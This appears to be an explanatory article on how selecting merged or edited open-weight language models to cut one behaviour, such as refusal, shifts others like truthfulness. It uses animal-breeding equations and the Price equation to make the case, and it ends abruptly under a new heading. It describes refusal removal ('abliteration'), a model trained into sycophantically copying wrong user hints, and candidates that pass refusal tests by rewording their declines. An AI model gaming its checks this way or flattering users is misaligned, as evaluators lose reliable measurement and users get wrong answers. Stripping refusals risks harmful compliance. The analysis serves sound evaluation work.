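# Side effects of selecting merged or edited language models to remove one behavior

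## How people search for a model without one unwanted behavior

A language model is a program that continues text. What it writes depends on its weights, billions of numbers that its developer sets by training. Some developers, including Meta, Alibaba, Google and Mistral AI, publish their models' weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can run such an open-weight model, alter its weights and publish the result. Hobbyists, researchers and companies have made thousands of altered versions, some of them only to remove a single habit, such as refusing too many requests or ending every story happily.

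One way to remove an unwanted behavior from a model is to make many versions of the model, test each one, and keep the version that shows the behavior least. Each version is called a candidate, and the unwanted behavior is called the target behavior. This method shares a drawback with animal breeding, where selecting for one trait usually changes other traits too. Breeders call the change in a second trait a correlated response, and they have equations that predict its size. Similarly, a search for a model that refuses less may produce one that is less truthful, gloomier, worse at judging its own accuracy, or slower to recognize harm, although nobody selected for any of that. How likely this is depends on where the candidates come from, how the search chooses among them, and what the tests measure.

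### Fine-tuning, task vectors and merging

Many candidates descend from fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a smaller body of text, such as medical questions or role-play, and it moves the weights a short way from where they were. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, treated that movement as something one can store and reuse. Their task vector is a subtraction, weight by weight, with θ standing for the full list of a model's weights:

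τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(original)

Adding τ to the original model gives the fine-tuned model. Adding half of τ gives a weaker version of the same change, and subtracting τ moves the original model away from the behavior learned in fine-tuning.

Merging combines the weights of several fine-tuned models, the parent models, into one model of the same size without any further training. The simplest recipe is linear averaging:

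θ(merged) = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂

Here λ is the first parent's share, between 0 and 1. Task arithmetic instead adds task vectors to the original model, each multiplied by its own coefficient: θ(merged) = θ(original) + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂.

Averaging the weights of two models that started from the same original usually produces another good model. Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* that two such models stay near each other, in a region where the loss (the error that training reduces) is low throughout. Their survey bounds the loss of the half-and-half average at no more than (L/8)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖² above the parents' mean loss, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the parents' weights and L limits how sharply the loss surface can bend. The guarantee therefore weakens with the square of the distance between the parents. Models trained separately from scratch generally cannot be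 merged this way, because differently numbered units may do the same job in the two networks.

Merging software also offers several refinements. SLERP, or spherical linear interpolation, follows an arc from one parent to the other. This preserves the length of the weight vector, whereas a straight average of two vectors that point in different directions is shorter. TIES sets the smallest changes in each task vector to zero. For each weight, it then picks the sign whose changes have the larger total size and averages only those changes. DARE sets a random share p of the entries in each task vector to zero and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p), so the expected change stays the same.

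A toy model with three weights shows how much the recipes can differ. Parent A's task vector is (0.4, −0.1, 0.3), and parent B's is (−0.2, 0.1, 0.6).

| Model | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Parent A | 1.40 | 0.90 | 1.30 |
| Parent B | 0.80 | 1.10 | 1.60 |
| Linear average, λ = 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| SLERP, halfway | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.47 |
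| Task arithmetic, both coefficients 1 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 1.90 |
| TIES, two largest changes from each parent | 1.40 | 1.00 | 1.45 |

The parents change the first weight in opposite directions. Averaging gives a value halfway between theirs, while TIES keeps A's change, which is larger, and drops B's. If B's cheerful tone depended on its low first weight, the TIES merge would lose the tone and the average would keep some of it. DARE is random. With p = 0.5, one draw might turn A's task vector into (0.8, 0, 0) and the next might turn it into something else, so the same two parents can yield many different candidates. In a real model, nobody can predict the outcome from the weights, so people make the merge and test it.

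People often try only one merge. The maker of *Negative Drummer*, a merge of two 70-billion-parameter models, liked one parent's fuller prose and hoped the other parent would balance the first one's positivity bias. But merging without a search tends to gain little on general tests. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) used four open-weight models and twelve public fine-tuned versions of each. The researchers merged random subsets of these versions and ran sixteen benchmarks. Of the merging methods they tested, only plain task arithmetic reliably beat both the original model and every parent, generally by less than one percent.

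### Random changes and targeted edits

A search can start from a single parent model. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made candidates by adding a little random noise to every weight: θ′ = θ + σε, where ε is a random draw and σ, often 0.001, sets the size of the noise. In the Qwen2.5 family, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the share of random changes that improved performance on a given task grew with model size. Picking the best 50 of thousands of candidates and combining their answers by vote mostly matched or beat standard training methods with the same amount of training compute. A year earlier, in *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*, Abrantes, Lange and Tang (2025) had left random mutation out of their language-model experiments, saying that it does not work well on large models.

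Researchers disagree about what the winning candidates have gained. Gan and Isola traced much of the improvement on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to formatting. In a 3-billion-parameter model, 19.0% of the test questions became correct because the answer now appeared in the form the checker expected, and 12.3% because the model now solved the problem. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) recovers the gains without changing the weights, by adding a fixed random bias to the scores from which the model picks its next word. A search for a model that doesn't refuse can be misled in a similar way if its test recognizes refusals by their wording, because a candidate can win by declining in words the test doesn't recognize.

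One proposed explanation for why such small changes do so much is that fine-tuning mostly shifts the model in the same way on every input. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, fine-tuned 18 models on 26 benchmarks, then replaced what the fine-tuning added with its average, which is the same for every input. The average alone kept about 85% of the gain. If fine-tuning mostly works like this, it acts on every prompt, including those that no test of the target behavior contains.

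Targeted edits start from a guess about where the behavior is located in the model. One such edit is subtracting a task vector. People train a copy of the model to show the unwanted behavior, compute the difference between the copy's weights and the original's, and move the original's weights in the opposite direction. Each strength of subtraction gives another candidate. Refusal removal, or abliteration, edits a model's weights so that an internal direction associated with refusing no longer has an effect.

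### The search loop

Wherever the candidates come from, the searcher makes a batch, scores each one on the target behavior and keeps the best. The searcher can then stop or use those models to make the next batch.

Ilharco and colleagues ran an early version with a single round. They found 427 compatible models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing weights, added each one's task vector in turn to a model of their own, and kept whichever result did best on held-out data. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (Akiba, Shing and colleagues, 2024), from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, made the full loop well known. Akiba, Shing and colleagues wrote that many people saw merging as "a form of black art or alchemy", and set out to replace intuition with an evolutionary algorithm. Their merges combined TIES with DARE and had separate settings for each layer of the network. An algorithm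 called CMA-ES drew a batch of settings, scored the resulting models on the chosen task, and shifted its next draws toward the settings that had scored well. A second search left the weights unchanged and evolved the route that text takes through the layers of different models. The method combined a Japanese model with mathematics models to produce a 7-billion-parameter model that could do mathematics in Japanese and outscored some earlier Japanese models ten times its size.

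Later methods changed how the search combines models. Abrantes and colleagues, also at Sakana AI, keep an archive of models and merge two at a time, cutting the list of weights at a random point and mixing the parents in different proportions on either side. Candidates share a limited amount of credit for each test question, so a model that answers questions few others can answer tends to be kept. They used this method to merge a mathematics specialist with a web shopping specialist. The merged models averaged 63.5 over the two tests, against 49.1 for CMA-ES. However, they scored 40.2 in mathematics, compared with 74.2 for the specialist parent, and this loss was visible only because mathematics was one of the two tests. In the same paper, image models that the search had scored only on Japanese captions could still follow English ones, even though the search had not tested that ability.

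*EvoGM* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the scores from each round of merges to generate the next candidates. It begins by scoring an even average of the parents, the parents themselves and some random mixtures. The top 30% are labeled winners and the rest losers. A small neural network learns to turn the losers' merging coefficients into ones that resemble the winners', and it proposes the next candidates. After each round, the best merges replace the original parents. One target was truthfulness, measured by the TruthfulQA benchmark. The winning merge scored 0.540 on the questions used in the search and 0.441 on fresh ones, while the unmerged model scored 0.460 and 0.425. The merge's lead therefore shrank from 8 points to 1.6 on fresh questions. Part of the top scorer's lead in any batch comes from luck, and this applies equally to a search for less refusal.

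Such searches used to be limited to people with a lot of hardware, since a run may need hundreds of evaluations. *Model Merging* (2026) describes ways to drastically reduce the computation required, and Song and Zheng report that one method, MERGE3, makes evolutionary merging feasible on consumer graphics cards. They also describe Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next merge. It needs fewer trials when the search varies only the mixing coefficients.

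Some searches use many candidates to update a model instead of keeping the best one. Evolution strategies perturb a model many times, then move the original toward the perturbations in proportion to how well they scored. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) applied this method to models with billions of parameters. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) found that the original can keep improving even when every perturbed model is worse than it, because the scores still indicate a useful direction. Weighting candidates this way is also a form of selection, but a list of surviving candidates would not show it.

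### Refusal, forced positivity and the measures

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the training tends to go too far, so a model may also refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer process. Two separate measures track these behaviors: harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests that the model carries out, and refusal of harmless requests, the share of harmless requests that it declines. A search that scores only the overall refusal rate cannot distinguish a candidate that has stopped refusing harmless requests from one that now complies with any request.

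Forced positivity is the habit of making stories and answers cheerful or conciliatory when the user has not asked for it. *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (2024) found that plots of steady decline made up 14.6% of human stories but only 1.3% of those by GPT-4, a leading model at the time. Plots of steady rise made up 4.4% of the human stories and 13.0% of GPT-4's. A survey, *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), also reports a lean toward pleasant, low-intensity emotion. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that in role-play, three models could not fully play characters with antisocial attitudes, even when the character description stated those attitudes explicitly.

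In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had versions of one 32-billion-parameter model from successive training stages continue the same human stories. In the later stages, conflict and surprise became rarer and neutral sentences more common, while other emotions stayed fairly level. A score for forced positivity should therefore distinguish added cheer from lost conflict, since a candidate model could fix one without the other.

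A model's optimism about real events is separate from the tone of its fiction. *OptimismBench* (2026) measures whether a model's forecasts lean toward good or bad outcomes. In all six subject areas, GPT-5.4-mini leaned toward good outcomes, with skews from +9.4 to +19.9, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned toward bad ones, with skews from −5.7 to −11.6. Someone who selects a model for darker fiction therefore has reason to check its forecasts too, and cannot assume which way they lean.

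Three further measures are used to catch side effects. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, with questions such as what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot. Avoiding misconceptions is only one part of being truthful.

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. To compute calibration error, researchers group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the group's size. If a model is 90% confident in each of 100 answers and gets 70 right, that group's gap is 0.2. Calibration can worsen even when the model gets no more answers wrong, if its confidence rises.

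KL divergence measures how far an edited model's output probabilities have moved from the original's on a given set of prompts. If P(x) is the original model's probability for a continuation x and Q(x) the edited model's, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

with the sum running over all continuations. Suppose the original model begins a reply with a refusal 90% of the time and the edited one 50% of the time. Counting only those two outcomes, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Identical models score zero. The figure covers only the prompts in the set, so it can miss changes elsewhere, and it does not tell whether a change was for the better.

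### What different experiments can show

A comparison across many candidates scores each one on several behaviors and measures how closely each pair of behaviors rises and falls together, which is their trait correlation. This evidence bears most directly on a search because the search picks from such a group, though a correlation doesn't show why two behaviors vary together. Gan and Isola ranked 500 random perturbations on seven tasks and computed spectral discordance, which is one minus the average correlation between pairs of tasks. It rose toward one as models grew, so in larger models a candidate's rank on one task predicted its rank on another less well, on average. An average correlation near zero can hide strong correlations of opposite sign, though, and they did find clusters of candidates that shared strengths and weaknesses, such as doing well at mathematics and badly at chemistry.

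Some studies test a model before and after a single edit. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. Toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly a model predicts it, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. A random vector of the same size changed neither number, so the edit's direction mattered and not just its size. They also trained a copy to do worse on the toxic text. It produced no toxic output, but only because the model no longer worked, with a perplexity above ten billion. A good result on one model may not hold for another. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) reports that on the larger Llama 2 7B, plain subtraction could not remove toxicity without harming reasoning and general knowledge, and attributes this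 to components that the toxic task vector shares with others. Such comparisons can show that a particular edit changed a second behavior, but not how that behavior varies among the other candidates a search might have chosen.

In a fine-tuning experiment, researchers train a model on chosen material and then test behaviors that the material did not cover. With a proper control group, this shows that the training caused the change, but training alters many weights at once, and the model may learn more from the material than the researchers intended. Li and colleagues compared existing training stages and identified the stage at which stories flatten, but they do not claim to know which data or rewards caused the flattening. They also prompted the raw model differently from the first fine-tuned stage, so training may not explain all of the difference between those two.

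Comparisons across many candidates are the scarcest of the three. They take a lot of computation because every test has to be run on every candidate, and people who run searches have little reason to publish scores for the candidates they reject. Jiang and colleagues report the winning merge's score on each benchmark, and Hitit and colleagues report averages over their random subsets, but neither set of results shows how traits correlate across candidates. Gan and Isola's results for 500 candidates do show this, but for mathematics, coding, story writing and chemistry. For refusal and tone, searchers mostly have to infer correlations from edits and fine-tuning runs on single models.

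## Why choosing on one trait moves others

Breeders saw the side effects of selection long before they could explain them. In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Charles Darwin noted that hairless dogs have imperfect teeth and that pigeons with short beaks have small feet. He concluded that anyone who keeps selecting for one peculiarity will almost certainly alter other parts of the animal by accident, because of laws of correlation that he called mysterious. Geneticists have since worked out equations for these side effects. The equations need only a few measured quantities, most of which have a counterpart in a search among language models.

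### Milk yield and fertility in cattle

Between 1964 and 2004, breeders selected American Holstein cows mainly for milk. Annual yield per cow rose by 79%, from 6,309 to 11,324 kilograms, and the time a cow took to conceive rose by about 30 days. These figures alone don't show that selection was responsible, because dairy farming also changed in many other ways. But the University of Minnesota had kept a line of Holsteins unselected since 1964 and managed it in the same way as its selected cows. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019) reports that milk yield and fertility both stayed level in the unselected line, while the selected line followed the national trend in both. Breeders were not selecting for low fertility, and the official genetic evaluations did not cover fertility until 2003.

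Ma and colleagues also found genetic evidence of the link. The parts of the genome that selection had altered included 198 genes with known roles in fertility. Among gene variants in those regions, effects on milk and on pregnancy were more negatively correlated than among variants in general.

Researchers have debated whether fertility fell because of a genetic tie to milk yield or because breeders neglected it. *Identification of loci associated with conception rate in primiparous Holstein cows* found correlations so small in its population that the true values could have been zero. Neglect alone doesn't explain the results from the Minnesota herd, though, because breeders also neglected fertility in the unselected line, where it didn't fall. A weak genetic link may also be enough to lower fertility if selection continues for decades. *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production*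 cites genetic correlations of only −0.15 and −0.18 between protein yield and two measures of fertility.

Other farm animals show similar problems. *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals* (Rauw, Kanis and colleagues, 1998) draws on more than a hundred studies of poultry, pigs and dairy cattle. In one of them, the bacterial disease erysipelas killed 11.8% of turkeys from a line bred for body weight, compared with 1.6% of an unselected line. *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production* (Van Marle-Köster and Visser, 2021) adds that such trade-offs are often worse on intensive farms.

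### The equations breeders use

To predict how far a trait will move, breeders start with the selection differential, S. This is the average of the animals they choose as parents minus the average of the whole herd or flock. Only part of that difference reaches the offspring, because some of the chosen animals were merely well fed or lucky. Heritability, h², is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences of the kind that parents pass on reliably. The response to selection, R, is how far the offspring's average lies from the average of their parents' whole generation:

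R = h²S

LibreTexts' *The Response to Phenotypic Selection*, an online textbook chapter, derives this breeder's equation by fitting a straight line, with slope h², that predicts an offspring's trait value from the average of its two parents. Body weight in meat chickens has a heritability of about 0.4, according to Rauw and colleagues. If a breeder chooses birds that are 500 grams heavier than the flock's average, their chicks should grow to be about 200 grams heavier than that average. When heritability is close to zero, even the strictest selection produces almost no change (Walsh, 2016).

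Dividing S by the trait's standard deviation, the typical distance of an animal from the average, gives the selection intensity, i. It measures how extreme the chosen animals are, whatever the units. The correlated response in a second trait is then

CR = i · h · r · σ

where h is the square root of the selected trait's heritability, r is the genetic correlation between the traits, and σ is the standard deviation of the genetic differences in the second trait. The genetic correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the genetic influences on the two traits rise and fall together. Rauw and colleagues use the second trait's total standard deviation and multiply it by the square root of that trait's own heritability, which comes to the same thing. If breeders express both traits in genetic standard deviations, the formula shrinks to the direct response times r. *Genetic parameters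 and potential of reducing tail and ear damage in pigs* uses this short form.

The correlation a farmer observes between two traits can differ from the genetic correlation, r, in size and even in sign, because it reflects both genes and environment. Good feed, for example, might make some cows both more productive and more fertile, even while the genes that raise yield lower fertility. Genetic correlations arise when one gene affects both traits (pleiotropy) or when genes for the two traits sit close together on a chromosome and are inherited together (linkage). The counterparts in models are shared mechanism and shared ancestry.

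### One round of choosing among candidates

A searcher who keeps the best of 200 candidates uses that model unchanged instead of breeding from it, so nothing is lost between parent and offspring. The searcher does lose whatever part of the winner's score was luck, much as EvoGM's winning merge lost most of its lead on fresh questions. In one round of selection, heritability is therefore replaced by reliability, the share of the variation in measured scores that reflects real differences between candidates. The trait correlation replaces the genetic correlation, and σ becomes the standard deviation of the real differences between candidates in the second behavior.

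Heritability (h²) matters only when the searcher merges the selected models to make a new batch. It is the share of the parents' advantage that their merges keep. If the parents scored 20 points below their batch's average on refusal, and their merges averaged 12 points below it, h² in that round was 0.6.

An invented example shows the sizes involved. The best of 200 values from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, lies about 2.75 standard deviations from the mean on average, so i = 2.75. Suppose that measured refusal has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across the candidates and a reliability of 0.8. The winner then scores about 27.5 points below the average candidate, and the expected real difference is

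0.8 × 27.5 = 22 points

The other 5.5 points are luck and would disappear on a retest. Suppose also that real differences in truthfulness have a standard deviation of 3 points and correlate 0.5 with refusal, so candidates that refuse more also tend to be more truthful. The expected fall in truthfulness is

2.75 × √0.8 × 0.5 × 3 ≈ 3.7 points

even though the searcher never looked at truthfulness. With other correlations and batch sizes, the same formulas give these results:

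| Candidates | Intensity i | Fall in refusal | Fall in truthfulness, r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 12.3 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 18.0 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 22.0 | 1.5 | 3.7 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 25.9 | 1.7 | 4.3 | 7.0 |

The correlation changes the side effect but not the fall in refusal. *The genetic correlation between feed conversion ratio and growth rate* reports the same pattern in calculations for a fish breeding program. Selecting only for growth always produced the same gain in growth, but the amount of feed the fish needed changed more when its genetic correlation with growth was stronger. Someone searching for a model by refusal score alone could not tell which column of the table applied.

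Enlarging the batch from 10 candidates to 1,000 roughly doubles both changes. At a correlation of 0.5, the searcher loses about one point of truthfulness for every six-point drop in refusal, whatever the batch size. A more reliable refusal test also increases both changes. With a perfectly reliable test, refusal would fall by 24.6 points and truthfulness by 4.1, because the searcher would more often find the candidates that actually refuse least.

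These figures are averages over many imagined searches. In a single search, the winner's truthfulness would typically differ from the prediction by 2.7 points. In about one search in eleven, the winner would be at least as truthful as the average candidate. Checking one winner and finding nothing wrong therefore tells you little about the trait correlation.

The formulas also compare the winner with the average candidate, and the original model may differ from both. If the merges average 2 points less truthful than the original, and selection lowers truthfulness by another 3.7 points, the winner will end up about 5.7 points below the original. To separate the effect of merging from that of selection, a searcher can test some candidates picked at random, which serve the same purpose as Minnesota's unselected cows.

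### Many traits at once

The evolutionary biologist Russell Lande gave the breeder's equation a form that handles any number of traits:

Δz̄ = Gβ

Δz̄ lists the change in each trait's average. β, the selection gradient, lists how much each trait affects an individual's chance of success when the other traits stay the same. G is a square table with each trait's genetic variance (the square of its standard deviation) on the diagonal and the covariances between traits everywhere else. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by both traits' standard deviations. For two traits, LibreTexts' *The Response of Multiple Traits to Selection* writes the equation out as

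R₁ = V₁β₁ + V₁₂β₂

R₂ = V₂β₂ + V₁₂β₁

where V₁ and V₂ are the variances and V₁₂ is the covariance.

In the search above, let trait 1 be refusal and trait 2 truthfulness. Truthfulness does not affect the choice, so β₂ = 0. For refusal, β₁ is the selection differential divided by the variance of the measured scores, or −27.5/100 = −0.275. The real variance of refusal is 0.8 × 100 = 80, and its covariance with truthfulness is 0.5 × √80 × 3, or about 13.4. Refusal therefore changes by 80 × −0.275 = −22 points, and truthfulness changes by 13.4 × −0.275, or about −3.7 points, as before.

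Lande's form becomes more useful as the list of behaviors grows. Calibration, optimism and the ability to recognize harm each add a row and a column to G, and each tends to change if it covaries with refusal. Selecting for truthfulness as well makes β₂ positive, which is the idea behind breeders' selection indices.

### The Price equation

The equations so far forecast a change from quantities that someone has measured beforehand. In 1970 George Price, working in London, published an equation that makes no forecast but holds exactly for any population, whatever the distribution of its traits:

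Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Here z is the amount of a trait in each member of the population. A member's relative fitness, w, is its number of descendants divided by the population's average, so w averages 1. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of w and z, which is positive when members with more of the trait leave more descendants. E is the average over the population, and Δz is the difference in the trait between a member and its descendants. Biologists call the covariance the selection term and the rest the transmission term.

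Suppose four candidates score 60, 58, 55 and 51 on truthfulness (z), an average of 56, and the one with 51 refuses least. A searcher who keeps only that one gives it a w of 4 and the others a w of 0. The average of w times z is 4 × 51 / 4 = 51, so the covariance is 51 − 56 = −5, the winner's score minus the average. The searcher doesn't change the winner, so Δz is zero and selection accounts for the whole change. If the searcher then compresses the winner and its truthfulness drops again, that drop is part of the transmission term.

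### Trait hitchhiking in reinforcement learning

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) applies the Price equation to language models trained with reinforcement learning, not to merged models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. The paper uses GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which has the model write several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

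The population in their derivation consists of all the pairs of prompt and answer that one model might produce. Each pair has a trait score, s, such as how much the answer flatters the user. The counterpart of fitness is ω, the pair's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The model's average trait level, T, is E(s) before the step and E(ωs′) after it, where s′ is the pair's new score and Δs = s′ − s. Subtracting gives

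ΔT = E(ωs′) − E(s) = [E(ωs) − E(s)] + E(ωΔs)

Because ω averages 1, the part in brackets is the covariance of ω and s, and the result is the Price equation:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E(ωΔs)

If the trait is a property of the text itself, the same answer always gets the same score, so Δs is zero and only the covariance remains. Soubki and colleagues call a trait a hitchhiker when the reward does not target it but training still raises or lowers it by shifting probability toward or away from the answers that show it.

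The researchers started with a toy model small enough for exact calculation, a table of 512 prompts with 16 possible actions each. Each of the 8,192 prompt-action pairs had a hidden quality that set its chance of earning a reward. Some pairs also had a trait that did not affect the reward. The researchers varied how common the trait was and how closely it correlated with quality, then ran 2,000 training steps. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

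The equation reproduced these curves exactly because the match follows from algebra when the scores are fixed and the probabilities are known. With a real language model, researchers have to estimate the covariance from samples. In the toy model, estimates from at least 64 sampled pairs per step ended within 0.0052 of the true change in trait level, while smaller samples gave errors of up to 0.0244.

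#### Arithmetic with hints from the user

Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open-weight language model, on arithmetic questions with four options. In every condition except the control, each question came with a hint from the user, such as a guess that the answer was B. The hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the condition. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Each condition had three training runs of 100 steps.

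The trait was sycophancy, which here means going along with the user's hint. The researchers asked each of 512 questions in two versions, with a different wrong hint in each. They measured how much more often the model chose a wrong answer when the user suggested it than when the user suggested the other one. A model that ignores hints scores 0, and one that always copies them scores 1.

Blind guessing among four options is right 25% of the time, so copying a hint beats guessing only if the hint is right more often than that. Sycophancy was near zero at the end of training with no correct hints, 10% correct hints or 25% correct hints. One of the three runs with 50% correct hints ended up following almost every wrong hint, as did two of three at 75% and two of three at 90%. The control model got 99% of the questions right without a hint. In every condition, the equation's estimate of the change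 in sycophancy, averaged over the three runs, finished within 0.016 of the measured change.

That is close tracking on a scale where full copying counts as 1. But when hints were usually right, copying them was itself a way to earn rewards, whereas the trait in the toy model earned none. Runs in the same condition also moved in opposite directions, so knowing how often the hints were right would not have been enough to predict which run would turn sycophantic.

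#### Features inside the model

The remaining experiments followed traits inside a model. Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on the GSM8K mathematics problems and followed 15 features identified by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. Before training, five of the 15 had correlated most positively with correct answers, five most negatively, and five hardly at all. The researchers trained only the layers after the one where they measured the features, so the feature scores of any given answer stayed fixed and the transmission term stayed at zero.

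Over 20 training steps, the features with positive correlations generally rose and those with negative correlations fell. Across these ten features, the predicted and measured changes at each step had a correlation of 0.98 and a slope of 1.02, where a perfect match would give 1 for both. Most features stopped changing after three to five steps, although the model kept improving at mathematics. The initial correlation therefore predicted the direction of a feature's change, but not its size or duration.

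When the researchers let every layer change, the same text could produce different feature scores before and after training, so the transmission term contributed to the total change. It was on average 55.2% as large as the total change for features that had correlated positively with reward, but only 2.1% as large for those that had correlated negatively. One feature declined over the first three steps even though selection raised it by about 0.10, because the model's response to the same text weakened by about 0.15. Anyone who looked only at the net change would have concluded that selection was working against the feature.

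#### From answers to candidates

*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) shows why one covariance term can cover both reinforcement learning and merging. The derivation starts with any set of alternatives, each with a share of the whole, and assumes nothing about what they are or why their shares change. In a merge search, the alternatives are candidate models, and the searcher cuts every share but the winner's to zero. In reinforcement learning, they are answers, and training shifts their shares gradually. Frank also shows that as a population of parameter settings narrows to a single one, the slopes in his version of the equation become the gradients that ordinary training follows.

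However, the numbers don't apply directly to choosing among candidate models. Soubki and colleagues measured how traits vary together across one model's answers, while a searcher needs to know how they vary together across candidates. Cheerful answers could be less accurate than gloomy ones within every candidate, even if the most cheerful candidates were the most accurate overall. The study also doesn't offer a way to forecast side effects, because calculating ω requires the model as it is after the training step.

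### Where the breeding analogy strains

Searchers usually have few candidates from which to estimate a correlation. Rauw and colleagues warn that even breeders' estimates of genetic correlations are seldom very precise and may differ between populations. If ten candidates show a correlation of 0.5 between two traits, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.9. With 200 candidates, it runs from about 0.4 to 0.6. Both intervals assume that the candidates are independent, but merges of the same few parent models resemble each other, so 200 of them provide less information than 200 independent candidates would.

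The figure of 2.75 standard deviations assumes that refusal scores follow a bell curve, which they may not. If scores are spread evenly between two limits, the best of 200 is only about 1.7 standard deviations from the mean. Refusal can't fall below zero, so if the average candidate refuses 15% of prompts, the 22-point drop in the example is impossible. The relation between two behaviors may also be nonlinear. For example, truthfulness might hold steady across lightly edited candidates but collapse in the most heavily edited ones. Because the selected candidate comes from the extreme of the batch, a correlation that mostly reflects the middle would then underestimate how much truthfulness that candidate loses.

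Thresholds cause a related problem. Breeders treat some all-or-nothing traits in animals, such as an extra toe, as the result of an underlying tendency that varies smoothly and produces the trait once it passes a certain level. Refusal is similar, since a model either refuses a given prompt or doesn't. Suppose a model's tendency to refuse varies across prompts along a bell curve. Cutting its refusals from 50% to 48% then takes a shift of 0.05 standard deviations, while cutting them from 3% to 1% takes a shift of about 0.45, nine times as large. If truthfulness falls along with the underlying tendency, removing those last two points of refusal could lower truthfulness nine times as much as removing two points in the middle of the range. The last two points are also the hardest to measure, since a test with 100 prompts can barely distinguish a 3% refusal rate from a 1% rate.

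Animal offspring often don't fall halfway between their parents, because some gene variants are dominant, which means that one copy has more than half the effect of two. *Quantitative Genetics of Genomic Imprinting* confirms that the breeder's equation is exact only when dominance contributes nothing to the variation. For an ordinary dominant trait, the true response is smaller than the equation predicts. Likewise, averaging the weights of two winning models need not average their behavior. If one parent refuses 60% of prompts and the other 10%, their merge could refuse 35%, or 12%, or 55%. The calculation for a single round still holds, because the searcher scores the merges themselves, but the next round is hard to forecast from the parents' scores.

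*An exact form of the breeder's equation* lists what else such a forecast leaves out. It splits the total change in the Price equation into five components, only one of which is the familiar response to selection. Three others cover systematic differences between offspring and their parents. For example, if a merging method weakened every parent's behaviors, refusal would fall from one round to the next even if the searcher chose parents at random. The fifth is a spurious response, which comes from a covariance between the parents' fitness and the offspring's trait.

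Correlations also change during selection. Candidates kept because they rarely refuse differ less in refusal, so refusal can explain less of the variation in their other traits. In cattle, the link between milk yield and fertility seems to have shifted over time. A review cited by Rauw and colleagues found little or no association in data from before 1970, but reports of a negative one became more frequent after 1975 as yields rose. Genetic correlations depend heavily on how common each gene variant is, and selection changes this. Ma and colleagues found that forty years of selection had shifted the frequencies of about 40% of the genetic markers they examined by at least 10 percentage points. A merge search might change in a similar way, with early rounds finding candidates that refuse less without being less truthful, and later rounds finding only candidates that lose truthfulness as they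 refuse less.

Forecasts of selection's effects can fail even in a controlled breeding experiment. *Unidirectional response to bidirectional selection on body size II. Quantitative genetics* describes an experiment in which researchers selected one line of animals for large bodies and another for small ones. They predicted the results from genetic variances and covariances estimated in an unselected control line. Body size changed less than predicted, and neither estimation error nor chance could explain the difference. For maturity, the correlated trait, the researchers predicted the wrong direction of change. People who merge models can at least avoid relying on old estimates by testing truthfulness again in every new batch.

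## Behaviors that share a mechanism: refusal and truthfulness

Two behaviors share a mechanism when one internal component of a model affects both, so that changing the component changes both behaviors. This is the counterpart of pleiotropy, in which one gene affects two traits. The component might be a group of weights, or a pattern in the model's internal activity that makes both refusals and truthful answers more likely.

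If refusal and truthfulness share a mechanism, they should change together whether the searcher makes candidates by merging different parent models, adding random noise, fine-tuning or direct editing, provided that the method changes the shared component. If the correlation disappears when the searcher switches to other parents, it more likely came from the original parents. A correlation that appears with every method still doesn't prove a shared mechanism, because a truthfulness benchmark that partly measures refusal would produce the same result.

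Refusal and truthfulness are a good pair to test. Several groups have removed refusal from models and then measured truthfulness, and another has made a model more truthful and then measured refusal.

### How removing one direction shifts another

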